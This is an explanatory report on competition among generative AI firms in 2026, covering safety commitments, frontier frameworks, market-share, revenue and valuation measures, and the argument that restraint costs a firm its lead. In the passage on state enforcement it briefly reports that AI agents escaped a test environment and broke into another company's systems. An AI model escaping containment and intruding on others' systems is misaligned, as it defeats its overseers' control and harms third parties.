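# Competition in generative AI and whether governance commitments cost firms their lead

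## What governance commitments and industry leadership mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or video on request. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, xAI and several Chinese firms compete to build the best models and to win users, business customers and capital. Many of these companies have publicly promised to limit what they build, release or sell. A common claim is that a firm that restrains itself on ethical or safety grounds will lose its lead to firms that do not.

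The claim that governance commitments cost firms their lead is about as old as the generative AI market. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Axios article *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* warned that "beat-the-competition pressures" could overwhelm the industry's pledges to deploy AI responsibly. Its main examples were Google and Meta. Many observers believed that both had internal tools as good as ChatGPT but had held them back for fear of offence or liability, while OpenAI, then small and with less to lose, went ahead. Google had by then reportedly declared a "code red" to ship its AI projects faster. This could be evidence that Google lost its lead through restraint, or that it was mainly protecting a large existing business and ethics played a minor part. To choose between those readings, we need to define a commitment and a lead, and establish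 what it would take for a commitment to make a firm lose its lead.

### Frontier models

Most of the commitments at issue concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, and drafters have defined the term in different ways. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of wording in the promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. The July version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced. Under the July wording, a firm that trailed the field could release new models for years without the promise applying to any of them.

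California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A fixed threshold is easier to check than a comparison with rivals, but it becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, so a state department must reconsider the definition every year.

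### Five kinds of commitment

A governance commitment is a public promise by a firm to limit or control how it develops, releases or sells AI. The five main kinds differ considerably in who can hold the firm to its promise.

AI principles are general statements of the values a firm says its AI work will follow, sometimes with a list of uses it refuses. Google's 2018 principles, which ruled out weapons, are the best-known example. The firm is almost entirely responsible for enforcing its own principles. Employees can protest and journalists can embarrass the firm, but it wrote the principles and can change them.

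Use restrictions are contract terms or policies that forbid customers to use a model for certain purposes. For example, the policy Meta released with its Llama 2 model in 2023 forbade military use. The supplier can enforce a restriction by closing the customer's account or suing for breach of contract, though there may be no account to close if customers download and run the model themselves, as they do with Llama 2. The restriction binds the customer, but the supplier can usually waive it for a buyer it wants to keep.

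In a frontier safety framework, a firm names dangerous capabilities and the protections it will apply when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. In OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches "High" capability, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, the company promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also be in place during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks had conditions for halting deployment but not development. According to METR's running index, *Frontier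 AI Safety Policies*, six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework despite agreeing to do so under commitments launched at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Until 2026 these frameworks were as voluntary as AI principles. SB 53 now requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the state's Attorney General can bring a civil action for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million cutoff. More fundamentally, firms still largely choose their own thresholds. A firm that makes a material change to its framework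 must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but that clause doesn't prevent the new version from being weaker. Several firms have revised their frameworks.

Voluntary promises to governments are often hard to enforce, however solemn they look. The 2023 White House commitments, which included outside testing of models and protection of model weights (the numerical parameters needed to copy a model), had no penalties or monitoring. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to disclose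 its security measures, so the scores are better evidence of disclosure than of conduct.

The newest promise of this kind is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India took this to mean political and reputational pressure, since the accord creates no penalty (*Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). The accord also does not cover every competitor, as Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super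 intelligence’ accord*.

A company can also build a commitment into its legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since 2025. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so members of the public cannot sue them for neglecting the mission. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be a $2 billion stake in a private company worth $100 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

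Courts also defer to the directors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that on July 29, 2026 a judge dismissed a challenge to a financing that could lift investors from about 25 percent of a company's stock to nearly 85. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The plaintiffs complained mainly about their own money, so nobody has yet tested a claim that directors betrayed the public benefit. Still, the public benefit corporation form seems mostly to protect directors who put safety ahead of profit, and to do little to compel those who would rather not.

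OpenAI is a special case because it began as a nonprofit. When it sought to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to complicate or perhaps halt the plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, later reached a deal that let the restructuring go ahead. A coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups wants him to reopen the deal, arguing in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that it fails to protect the nonprofit's mission.

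A state could also enforce any of the five kinds of commitment by suing for deception, because a public promise is a statement to customers. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and he wants a judge to order new practices and the surrender of profits from the risky ones, according to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, vague safety language will become riskier to publish, and firms might respond by keeping their promises better or by making fewer of them.

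### What a commitment can cost

A commitment can hurt a firm's competitive position in at least three ways.

- **Later release.** The firm tests a model, or adds protections to it, while a rival is already selling. How much this matters depends on whether there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in market position that comes from being first to sell. If customers switch easily, a delay of two months may cost roughly two months of sales. If they settle in with whoever came first, it may cost far more.
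- **Refused business.** The firm turns away a customer, or a use, that its policies forbid. The sale is gone and a rival may pick it up.
- **A less convenient product.** The customer stays within the rules and still puts up with something because of them: a refusal of a harmless request, an identity check, or the supplier's insistence on keeping records of prompts.

These losses require different kinds of evidence. Launch dates are public, but there may be no record of a contract that a firm never bid for, and customers irritated by refusals may leave without saying why.

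### Leadership needs a stated measure

"Leadership" on its own is too vague to test. By the observers' account, Google matched OpenAI in capability in late 2022 but had no public chatbot, so whether it was ahead or behind depends on the measure. From here on, leadership means a leading position on one of five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on tests of a model's general ability | Rankings vary with the choice of tests, and unreleased models often do not appear |
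| Users | People who use a product in a given week or month | A free user counts as much as a paying one, and some products come preinstalled |
| Paying businesses | The percentage of businesses in a sample that pay a given supplier (its paid adoption share) | Many businesses pay several suppliers, so shares can sum to more than 100 |
| Revenue | Sales, often one recent month multiplied by twelve | Companies differ in how they count sales made through partners |
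| Market value | What investors think the whole company is worth | For Google or Amazon it includes much that has little to do with generative AI |

A single commitment can affect measures of industry leadership by very different amounts. A firm that refuses a military contract gives up revenue, but its test scores don't change. A firm that withholds its best model may fall in public capability rankings while its existing products keep all their users. Anyone who claims that restraint made a firm lose its lead should therefore specify the measure they are using.

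### The causal question

Suppose we have fixed a firm, a commitment, a measure and a date. The question is then how the firm would have fared on that measure, at that date, without the commitment. Write *Y*₁ for its actual position and *Y*₀ for the position it would have held had it never made the promise. The cost of the commitment is

*Y*₀ − *Y*₁

and a negative result means that the commitment helped. The difficulty is that we only ever observe *Y*₁. Imagine a firm whose paid adoption share rises from 20 to 30 percent after it adopts a strict policy. If it would otherwise have reached 35, the policy cost it five points, even though the firm grew. Imagine another whose share falls from 30 to 20. If it would have fallen just as far anyway, the policy cost it nothing.

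The claim under test also requires that the commitment allow the firm to be overtaken by a rival that would otherwise have stayed behind. A setback alone is not enough, because a firm far enough ahead can absorb it and stay in front. The commitment must be unilateral, meaning that the firm keeps it whether or not its rivals do the same. If every competitor accepts the same delay, the delay alone need not put any of them behind.

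It also matters whether a commitment changed what a firm does. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose what they did differently because of their commitments, since signing one doesn't show that anything changed. The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that some measures in the 2026 accord were ones the companies already took or had already promised. A promise to continue as before can hardly slow a firm down, though it might earn the firm some goodwill.

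Comparing firms with strong and weak commitments does not get around the missing *Y*₀. One reason is that causation may run in reverse, with market position shaping a firm's commitments. In the White House scoring, the six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They may score well because leading firms can afford testers, security teams and people to write long public reports, so the scores don't show that keeping promises made them leaders.

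The other problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both the commitment and the outcome. Axios compared two image generators: OpenAI's Dall-E 2, which had built-in guardrails, and Stable Diffusion, which came from a smaller rival, had far fewer limits and "stole Dall-E's thunder". But the makers of Stable Diffusion had also let anyone download the model and run it for free. That helped the model spread, and it also made limits hard to impose, since users could remove them. Stable Diffusion might have been just as popular with every guardrail intact.

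## How the major AI developers compare at the end of 2026

Which company leads in generative AI at the end of 2026 depends on the measure. OpenAI has by far the most users. Anthropic has more paying business customers than OpenAI in the best-known American sample, and its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Google is second in users but well behind both companies in business customers on most measures. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it joined Microsoft and Apple among companies worth more than $1 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

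The figures come from sources with different methods and interests. Epoch AI, a research institute, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measure capability. Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, estimates users. Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and bill payment, counts how many of its customers pay each AI supplier. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports the news site VentureBeat's survey of business buyers. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports market estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives market values for December 1, and Tom's Hardware published the investment plans of the largest firms.

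| Measure | Date | Positions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, average of tests | September 2026 | Anthropic 58, OpenAI 53, Xiaomi 46 | Artificial Analysis |
| Capability, statistical scale | September 2026 | OpenAI 167 (highest) | Epoch AI |
| Monthly users | Third quarter 2026 | OpenAI about 1.4 billion, Google 591 million, Anthropic about 4% of the group | Sensor Tower |
| Paid adoption share, US | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Freedom Bunker, from Ramp data |
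| Paid adoption share, smaller suppliers | September 2026 | xAI 4.1%, DeepSeek 0.3%, Mistral AI 0.2% | Ramp |
| Main platform for AI agents | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Marshall |
| Business spending on direct model access | 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Rojas, from Menlo data |
| Quarterly revenue | Third quarter 2026 | Anthropic about $17 billion, OpenAI $10 billion | The Straits Times |
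| Market value | November–December 2026 | Anthropic about $1.4 trillion, OpenAI $1.25 trillion (sought from investors), Microsoft and Apple each above $1 trillion | Freedom Bunker, The Korea Times |
| Planned investment | For 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta about $725 billion together | Tom's Hardware |

Apple and Meta mostly offer AI as a feature of their own devices and social networks, so counts of paying AI customers are a poor measure of either company's position in AI.

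### Capability

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts models that have taken different tests on one scale. Epoch assumes that the score of model *m* on test *b* is roughly

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the difficulty of the test, α_b is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model can therefore get an index value without having taken most of the tests, as long as other models have taken the ones it did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

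Artificial Analysis scores models by running a fixed set of tests itself and averaging the results. On September 7, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 58. Xiaomi claims a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which would make it the highest-scoring model that anyone can download, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which scored 45 and 44.

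One index ranked OpenAI first in September, and the other soon ranked Anthropic first. They differ partly because of the choice of tests and the model settings. The score of 58 is for Opus 5.5 in its strongest and most expensive mode, and a business that pays for a cheaper mode gets a weaker model. Scores also go out of date quickly. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in the company's range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A release like that can win customers without changing the leader on either index.

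Some observers, including the AI newsletter writer thezvi, put more weight on how models perform in ordinary work. He thought Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and Astra impressed them. He judged that Opus 5.5 had clearly restored Anthropic's lead, at least until OpenAI's next models arrived. Google's new Argon model was still under evaluation, but he thought it was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the order of events in the Artificial Analysis scores.

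### Users

Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT had about 1.4 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026 and Google's Gemini had 591 million. Claude had only about 4 percent of the group's users, even after a burst of consumer growth that began in March amid Anthropic's dispute over military work. Freedom Bunker reported OpenAI's own figure as 1.2 billion weekly users, which is compatible with Sensor Tower's estimate because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

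Counts of app users exclude people who use a chatbot in a browser or a model inside another company's software. The second omission matters more for Claude than for ChatGPT, since programmers are a large part of Anthropic's business. Sensor Tower's ranking is probably still right, because browser users would have to favor the lower-ranked chatbots to an implausible degree to close a gap this wide.

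A large audience is worth less if few people pay. OpenAI told investors in the presentation that PYMNTS described that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. It has shown advertisements since February 2026 to earn money from the rest. In August it said that advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). That would be about 2 percent of OpenAI's current annualized sales.

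### Paying businesses

Ramp counts a firm as a supplier's customer if the firm paid that supplier any amount in a given month, whether by card, invoice or bank transfer. It identifies the payments from merchant names and the individual lines on receipts. Its sample now covers more than 85,000 American businesses.

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 35.9 percent of businesses used OpenAI in January 2026, 19.5 percent used Anthropic and 4.5 percent used Google. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4 percent to 32.3, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic's share was 43.8 percent in September and 44.8 percent in October, while OpenAI's was 40.6 percent in both months.

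Small movements in these shares deserve little attention because Ramp revises its data. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gave Anthropic 43.8 percent and OpenAI 39.8 percent for August, and Ramp has since lowered both by 0.3 points. Comparisons across editions are even less reliable. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, August 2026) gave Anthropic 41 percent and OpenAI 39 percent for May. If those figures are compared with the April figures as first published, both firms seem to have gained almost seven points in one month, which looks more like a change in the data than in the market. Within a single edition, the direction is clear, with Anthropic's share rising from 16.6 percent in October 2025 to 44.8 percent a year later, while OpenAI's began and ended at 40.6 percent.

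Ramp says that software start-ups make up less than 10 percent of its active customers, disputing critics who often describe its customers as technology start-ups. It says the rest include construction firms, dentists and churches. It accepts that its customers grow faster than the average American business and are keener on technology. They are also larger than the typical American firm, but Kitson noted that many of the largest companies are not customers because they manage their expenses through other providers, such as American Express.

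These gaps may distort the comparison of Google with the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, more than the comparison between those two. Big companies often buy access to models under negotiated contracts or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm that gets an AI assistant as part of its office software may make no separate AI payment that Ramp can detect. Ramp also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, so it probably undercounts the businesses that use OpenAI, given how many people use ChatGPT without paying.

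#### Customers and spending

In paid adoption share, a firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as a firm that spends millions. In Ramp's September data, the median firm that pays for AI spent $15.70 per employee in the month, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck, cites a Ramp finding that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Losing a few dozen of its largest customers could therefore seriously harm a supplier, even though losing a tenth of its customers might barely affect its revenue if they were all small spenders.

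Ramp therefore also tracks spending on tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers charge for heavy use. In the week ending October 23, Anthropic received 60.5 percent of this spending and OpenAI 35.1 percent, compared with 51.3 and 44.2 percent four weeks earlier. Part of the change was due to prices, since OpenAI's average price per million tokens fell by 42 percent over those four weeks and Anthropic's by 16 percent. OpenAI's share of spending fell by 9 percentage points, but its share of tokens fell by only 3. Because the whole market was growing, businesses bought roughly a quarter more tokens from OpenAI than before, so its smaller share of spending does not mean that customers were leaving.

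Figures for single weeks also exaggerate changes in spending. Over all of October, token spending rose by 0.5 percent at Anthropic and 2.1 percent at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Ramp warns that the token figures come only from customers who use its tool for managing such spending and do not represent all AI spending on its platform.

#### The VentureBeat survey

VentureBeat's August survey produced a very different ranking. Of 162 organisations that named a main platform for AI agents, 53 chose OpenAI, 39 chose Google and 18 chose Anthropic. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by reading a file, calling another program and deciding what to do next. VentureBeat asked which company's system coordinates those steps, not which model does the work or which company gets the most money, so an organisation that runs Claude on Microsoft's platform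 would count for Microsoft.

The survey is also small. Even if the 162 organisations were a random sample, the margin of error on the 9-point gap between OpenAI and Google would be about 11 points. OpenAI's 22-point lead over Anthropic is too big to be explained by sampling error. But the respondents were self-selected and came disproportionately from medium-sized companies outside the technology sector, where Anthropic may well be weaker. Marshall reports that Microsoft led the April–May round, Anthropic led in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, as the make-up of the sample changed. Businesses probably did not rebuild their systems that often. The survey's finding on depth of use is more useful. Of the organisations that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69 percent made it their main one, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's.

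#### The $34 billion coding market

Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times as much as the year before, a figure several outlets reported in November. Menlo, which discloses that it owns shares in Anthropic, combined a survey of nearly 400 American buyers with its own model of the market. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24 billion, or 70 percent. Rojas describes Anthropic as far ahead in coding, but the combined figure doesn't separate the two companies' shares. The separate estimate that Anthropic gets 55 percent of business spending on direct access to models, up from 40 percent, does support an overall lead for the company.

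Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to present Anthropic's market as large and Anthropic's share as high. The estimate also depends heavily on what Menlo chose to include. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) compared it with published figures for the same year from the research firms IDC ($307 billion) and Gartner ($1.478 trillion), and concluded that none of the three is wrong, because each covers different products and places.

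Brazilian card data provide some independent support for Menlo's ranking. Clara, a Latin American payments company, examined its Brazilian customers' corporate cards and found that Anthropic received 56 percent of their AI spending in October 2026, up from 8.2 percent a year earlier, according to Exame's *Claude passa o ChatGPT e fica com 56% do gasto com IA* (2026). OpenAI's share fell from 42.8 percent to 21.1 percent. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of paying firms in April, the same month as in Ramp's American data. Clara's figures leave out invoices and purchases through cloud providers, so they have some of the same gaps as Ramp's, but they come from a different country and card company.

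In the Brazilian data, spending on OpenAI almost tripled over the year in which its share halved. Among firms that paid OpenAI or Anthropic, 42.2 percent paid both. Much of Anthropic's gain therefore came from new spending, and a firm that adopted Claude did not necessarily give up ChatGPT.

### Revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and its operating loss was $567 million. Its revenue grew about 47 percent from the second quarter, after growing 144 percent the quarter before. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster, by almost 50 percent, to $10 billion. Those growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.5 billion for Anthropic and a little under $7 billion for OpenAI, so Anthropic was ahead by the spring.

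When a customer buys an AI developer's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* explains. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $80, although the developer receives $80 either way. This difference makes Anthropic's lead look bigger than it is, but it would have to be worth almost $7 billion in a single quarter to explain the whole lead.

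The difference in losses is even larger. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion. The loss was about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, according to Financial Times figures cited in Freedom Bunker.

News reports often instead project recent sales over a year to get a run rate, which can be unreliable. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI told investors that same month that the figure was about $50 billion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, when OpenAI's quarterly performance was running nearly 20 percent below its projections. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion comes to $40 billion over a year. A fast-growing company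 will have a run rate above its recent revenue, so $40 billion and $50 billion can both be right. The $70 billion figure is hard to reconcile with either, and the later reports should replace it.

A run rate also assumes that customers will keep buying at the same pace, which is less certain for Anthropic than for a company that sells subscriptions. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 ($13.1 billion of $16.3 billion) came from metered use, which customers can cut overnight. In September, Anthropic's token revenue from businesses on Ramp fell by 13 percent. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist Kharazian (2026), reports that total AI spending on Ramp's platform grew by only 1.65 percent in October.

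The large listed companies are difficult to place on this measure. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon publish audited accounts, but their cloud results combine AI sales with ordinary storage and hosting. Those results also include what AI developers pay them for computing, so when Anthropic grows, some of the growth also appears in Google's revenue.

### Anthropic's listing and market value

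Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and its shares began trading on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. SpaceX, which owns xAI, set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

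Anthropic's valuation changed sharply within two weeks. It was about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $2 trillion when the shares opened at $111.50. The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell another 8.5 percent the next day as the wider market dropped. By December 1 the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, less than at the offer price. That was about 30 percent below its opening valuation twelve days earlier, with no comparable change in its models or customers. Some of the buying also does not reflect investors' views of the company, since funds that track a share index must buy whatever enters it. The analytics firm Intropic expected such funds to buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

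OpenAI's valuation depends on a private negotiation with investors. It has sought $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, and has postponed its own listing until 2027. It completed an initial $11 billion of the round in November but was still struggling to close the rest on December 1. An asking price is weaker evidence of value than a price at which thousands of people trade every day. Anthropic's lead in valuation is also small enough that one bad week of trading could erase it.

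Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of it came from accounting charges on notes and similar instruments that it had issued to raise money. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same period, according to thezvi. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding.

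Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious matter. Its cloud computing agreements alone come to around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue annualises to about $68 billion. Most of these agreements cannot be cancelled. They include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Estimates of all its computing commitments range from roughly $800 billion to nearly $900 billion. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and lost sales, it would still have to make the payments it cannot cancel.

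Investors who dislike a costly precaution at Anthropic can sell their shares, but they can't vote out the management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders control. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors.

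### How often the lead changes

Leadership in business AI has changed hands at least twice since 2022. Okta (2026), a company that manages logins for businesses, dates the first mass success to June 2022, when Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, became generally available. Okta says Copilot gained an early lead by being first. ChatGPT appeared five months later and overtook Copilot as the best-known product. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of paying businesses.

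Spending changes faster than the number of customers, so a setback of a few weeks may show up in spending but not in customer counts. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, recorded more spending on OpenAI than on Anthropic in the week of September 7, for the first time since February 2024. In Ramp's data for the same month, spending on Astra overtook spending on Fable, whose price and data retention rules had put off some buyers. But Anthropic stayed ahead of OpenAI in Ramp's count of paying firms throughout this period.

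Rojas and Kitson disagree about how firmly customers are attached to their suppliers. Rojas argues that once a team has built its testing and review around one coding assistant, switching becomes expensive, so an early lead becomes harder to overturn. Kitson thinks companies change suppliers whenever a better model appears. The 2026 spending data mostly support Kitson. Businesses that have accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic can shift work between them without signing a new contract. But Rojas may be right that customers tend to stay, since OpenAI's paid adoption share is no lower than it was a year ago, even though Anthropic's nearly tripled. If customers do keep their accounts, a firm that falls behind with one model has a fair chance of winning the spending back with the next.

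### Distribution, chips and cash

The largest technology companies can fall behind in AI without running out of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, and they can draw on profits from advertising, shopping and software. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips and rent out the data centres that contain them. Google competes with Anthropic but is also its shareholder and supplier.

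Distribution is the other advantage. Google can put Gemini in front of anyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, and Microsoft can add AI to office software that companies already have. This appears to have worked well with consumers, as Google has 591 million monthly users despite a late start. It has worked much less well with businesses that pay for heavy use. Google's share of spending on direct model access fell from 21 to 9 percent in Menlo's estimates, and it received 1.9 percent of token spending in Ramp's October data. Ramp also reports that cached tokens, text that a model has already processed and can reuse, make up less than half as large a share of Google's usage as of its competitors'. Agents reuse a lot of text, so this suggests that businesses rarely choose Google's models for agents. The main evidence against that conclusion is that VentureBeat's respondents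 ranked Google second.

Several Chinese developers compete by letting anyone download their models, which brings in users but little direct revenue. DeepSeek's paid adoption share in the United States is only 0.3 percent. Ramp found in August that 3.6 percent of its customers used services that give access to downloadable models, including Chinese ones. Some Chinese developers are also reducing their dependence on American chip suppliers. EconoTimes reported in December that MiniMax designed its new M4 model to run well on processors from Huawei and Alibaba.

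These differences in resources affect how much a commitment would hurt each developer. If Google withheld a model for three months, its search business would keep funding its research. OpenAI has an operating loss of more than $10 billion a quarter and a funding round still open, so it would have to explain the delay to prospective investors. Anthropic has the cash to wait, but it relies almost entirely on selling access to its models and has already agreed to pay for the computers.

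## The case that restraint costs a firm its lead

Many people in the AI industry think a company that holds back alone will lose its lead, however much cash it has. Caution takes time and money. While the careful firm is still testing, a rival sells customers a better product or gets one to them earlier. The careful firm then has less revenue to train its next model, so it falls further behind. It also loses influence over safety, since governments and other developers listen most to the leaders. The least careful firm ends up with the market, and the restraint has achieved nothing.

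*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the economic part of this argument. A careful developer pays for better data, more testing and research into social effects. It may also have to accept worse performance, for example by limiting a self-driving car's speed, or give up lucrative products such as some kinds of facial recognition. Delay hurts a firm most when there is a first-mover advantage. The first firm to sell can keep its methods secret, make it expensive for users to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

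In a well-informed market, customers would reward careful firms. But Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot inspect the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. A careful firm therefore gets only part of the benefit of its caution, though it bears the full cost.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that firms that arrive second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists think these advantages usually outweigh those of being first. They therefore present their analysis as covering pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

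In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can move its rivals towards better safety practices by example, and that it has more influence when it is ahead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. By his account, then, a careful firm that lost its lead would lose only part of its influence. The argument also suits Anthropic, because it gives a safety-minded company a reason to race.

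### A two-firm example

An example with invented numbers shows when a firm earns more by being hasty. Two firms share a market worth 100. Being careful costs a firm 10, and being hasty costs it 15 in expected accidents. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is careful, it gets 30 of the market and its rival gets 70. The table gives one firm's earnings in each case.

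| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| **Firm is hasty** | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

A firm earns more by hurrying whether its rival is careful (55 rather than 40) or also hurries (35 rather than 20). Both firms therefore hurry and earn 35 each, although they would earn 40 each if both were careful.

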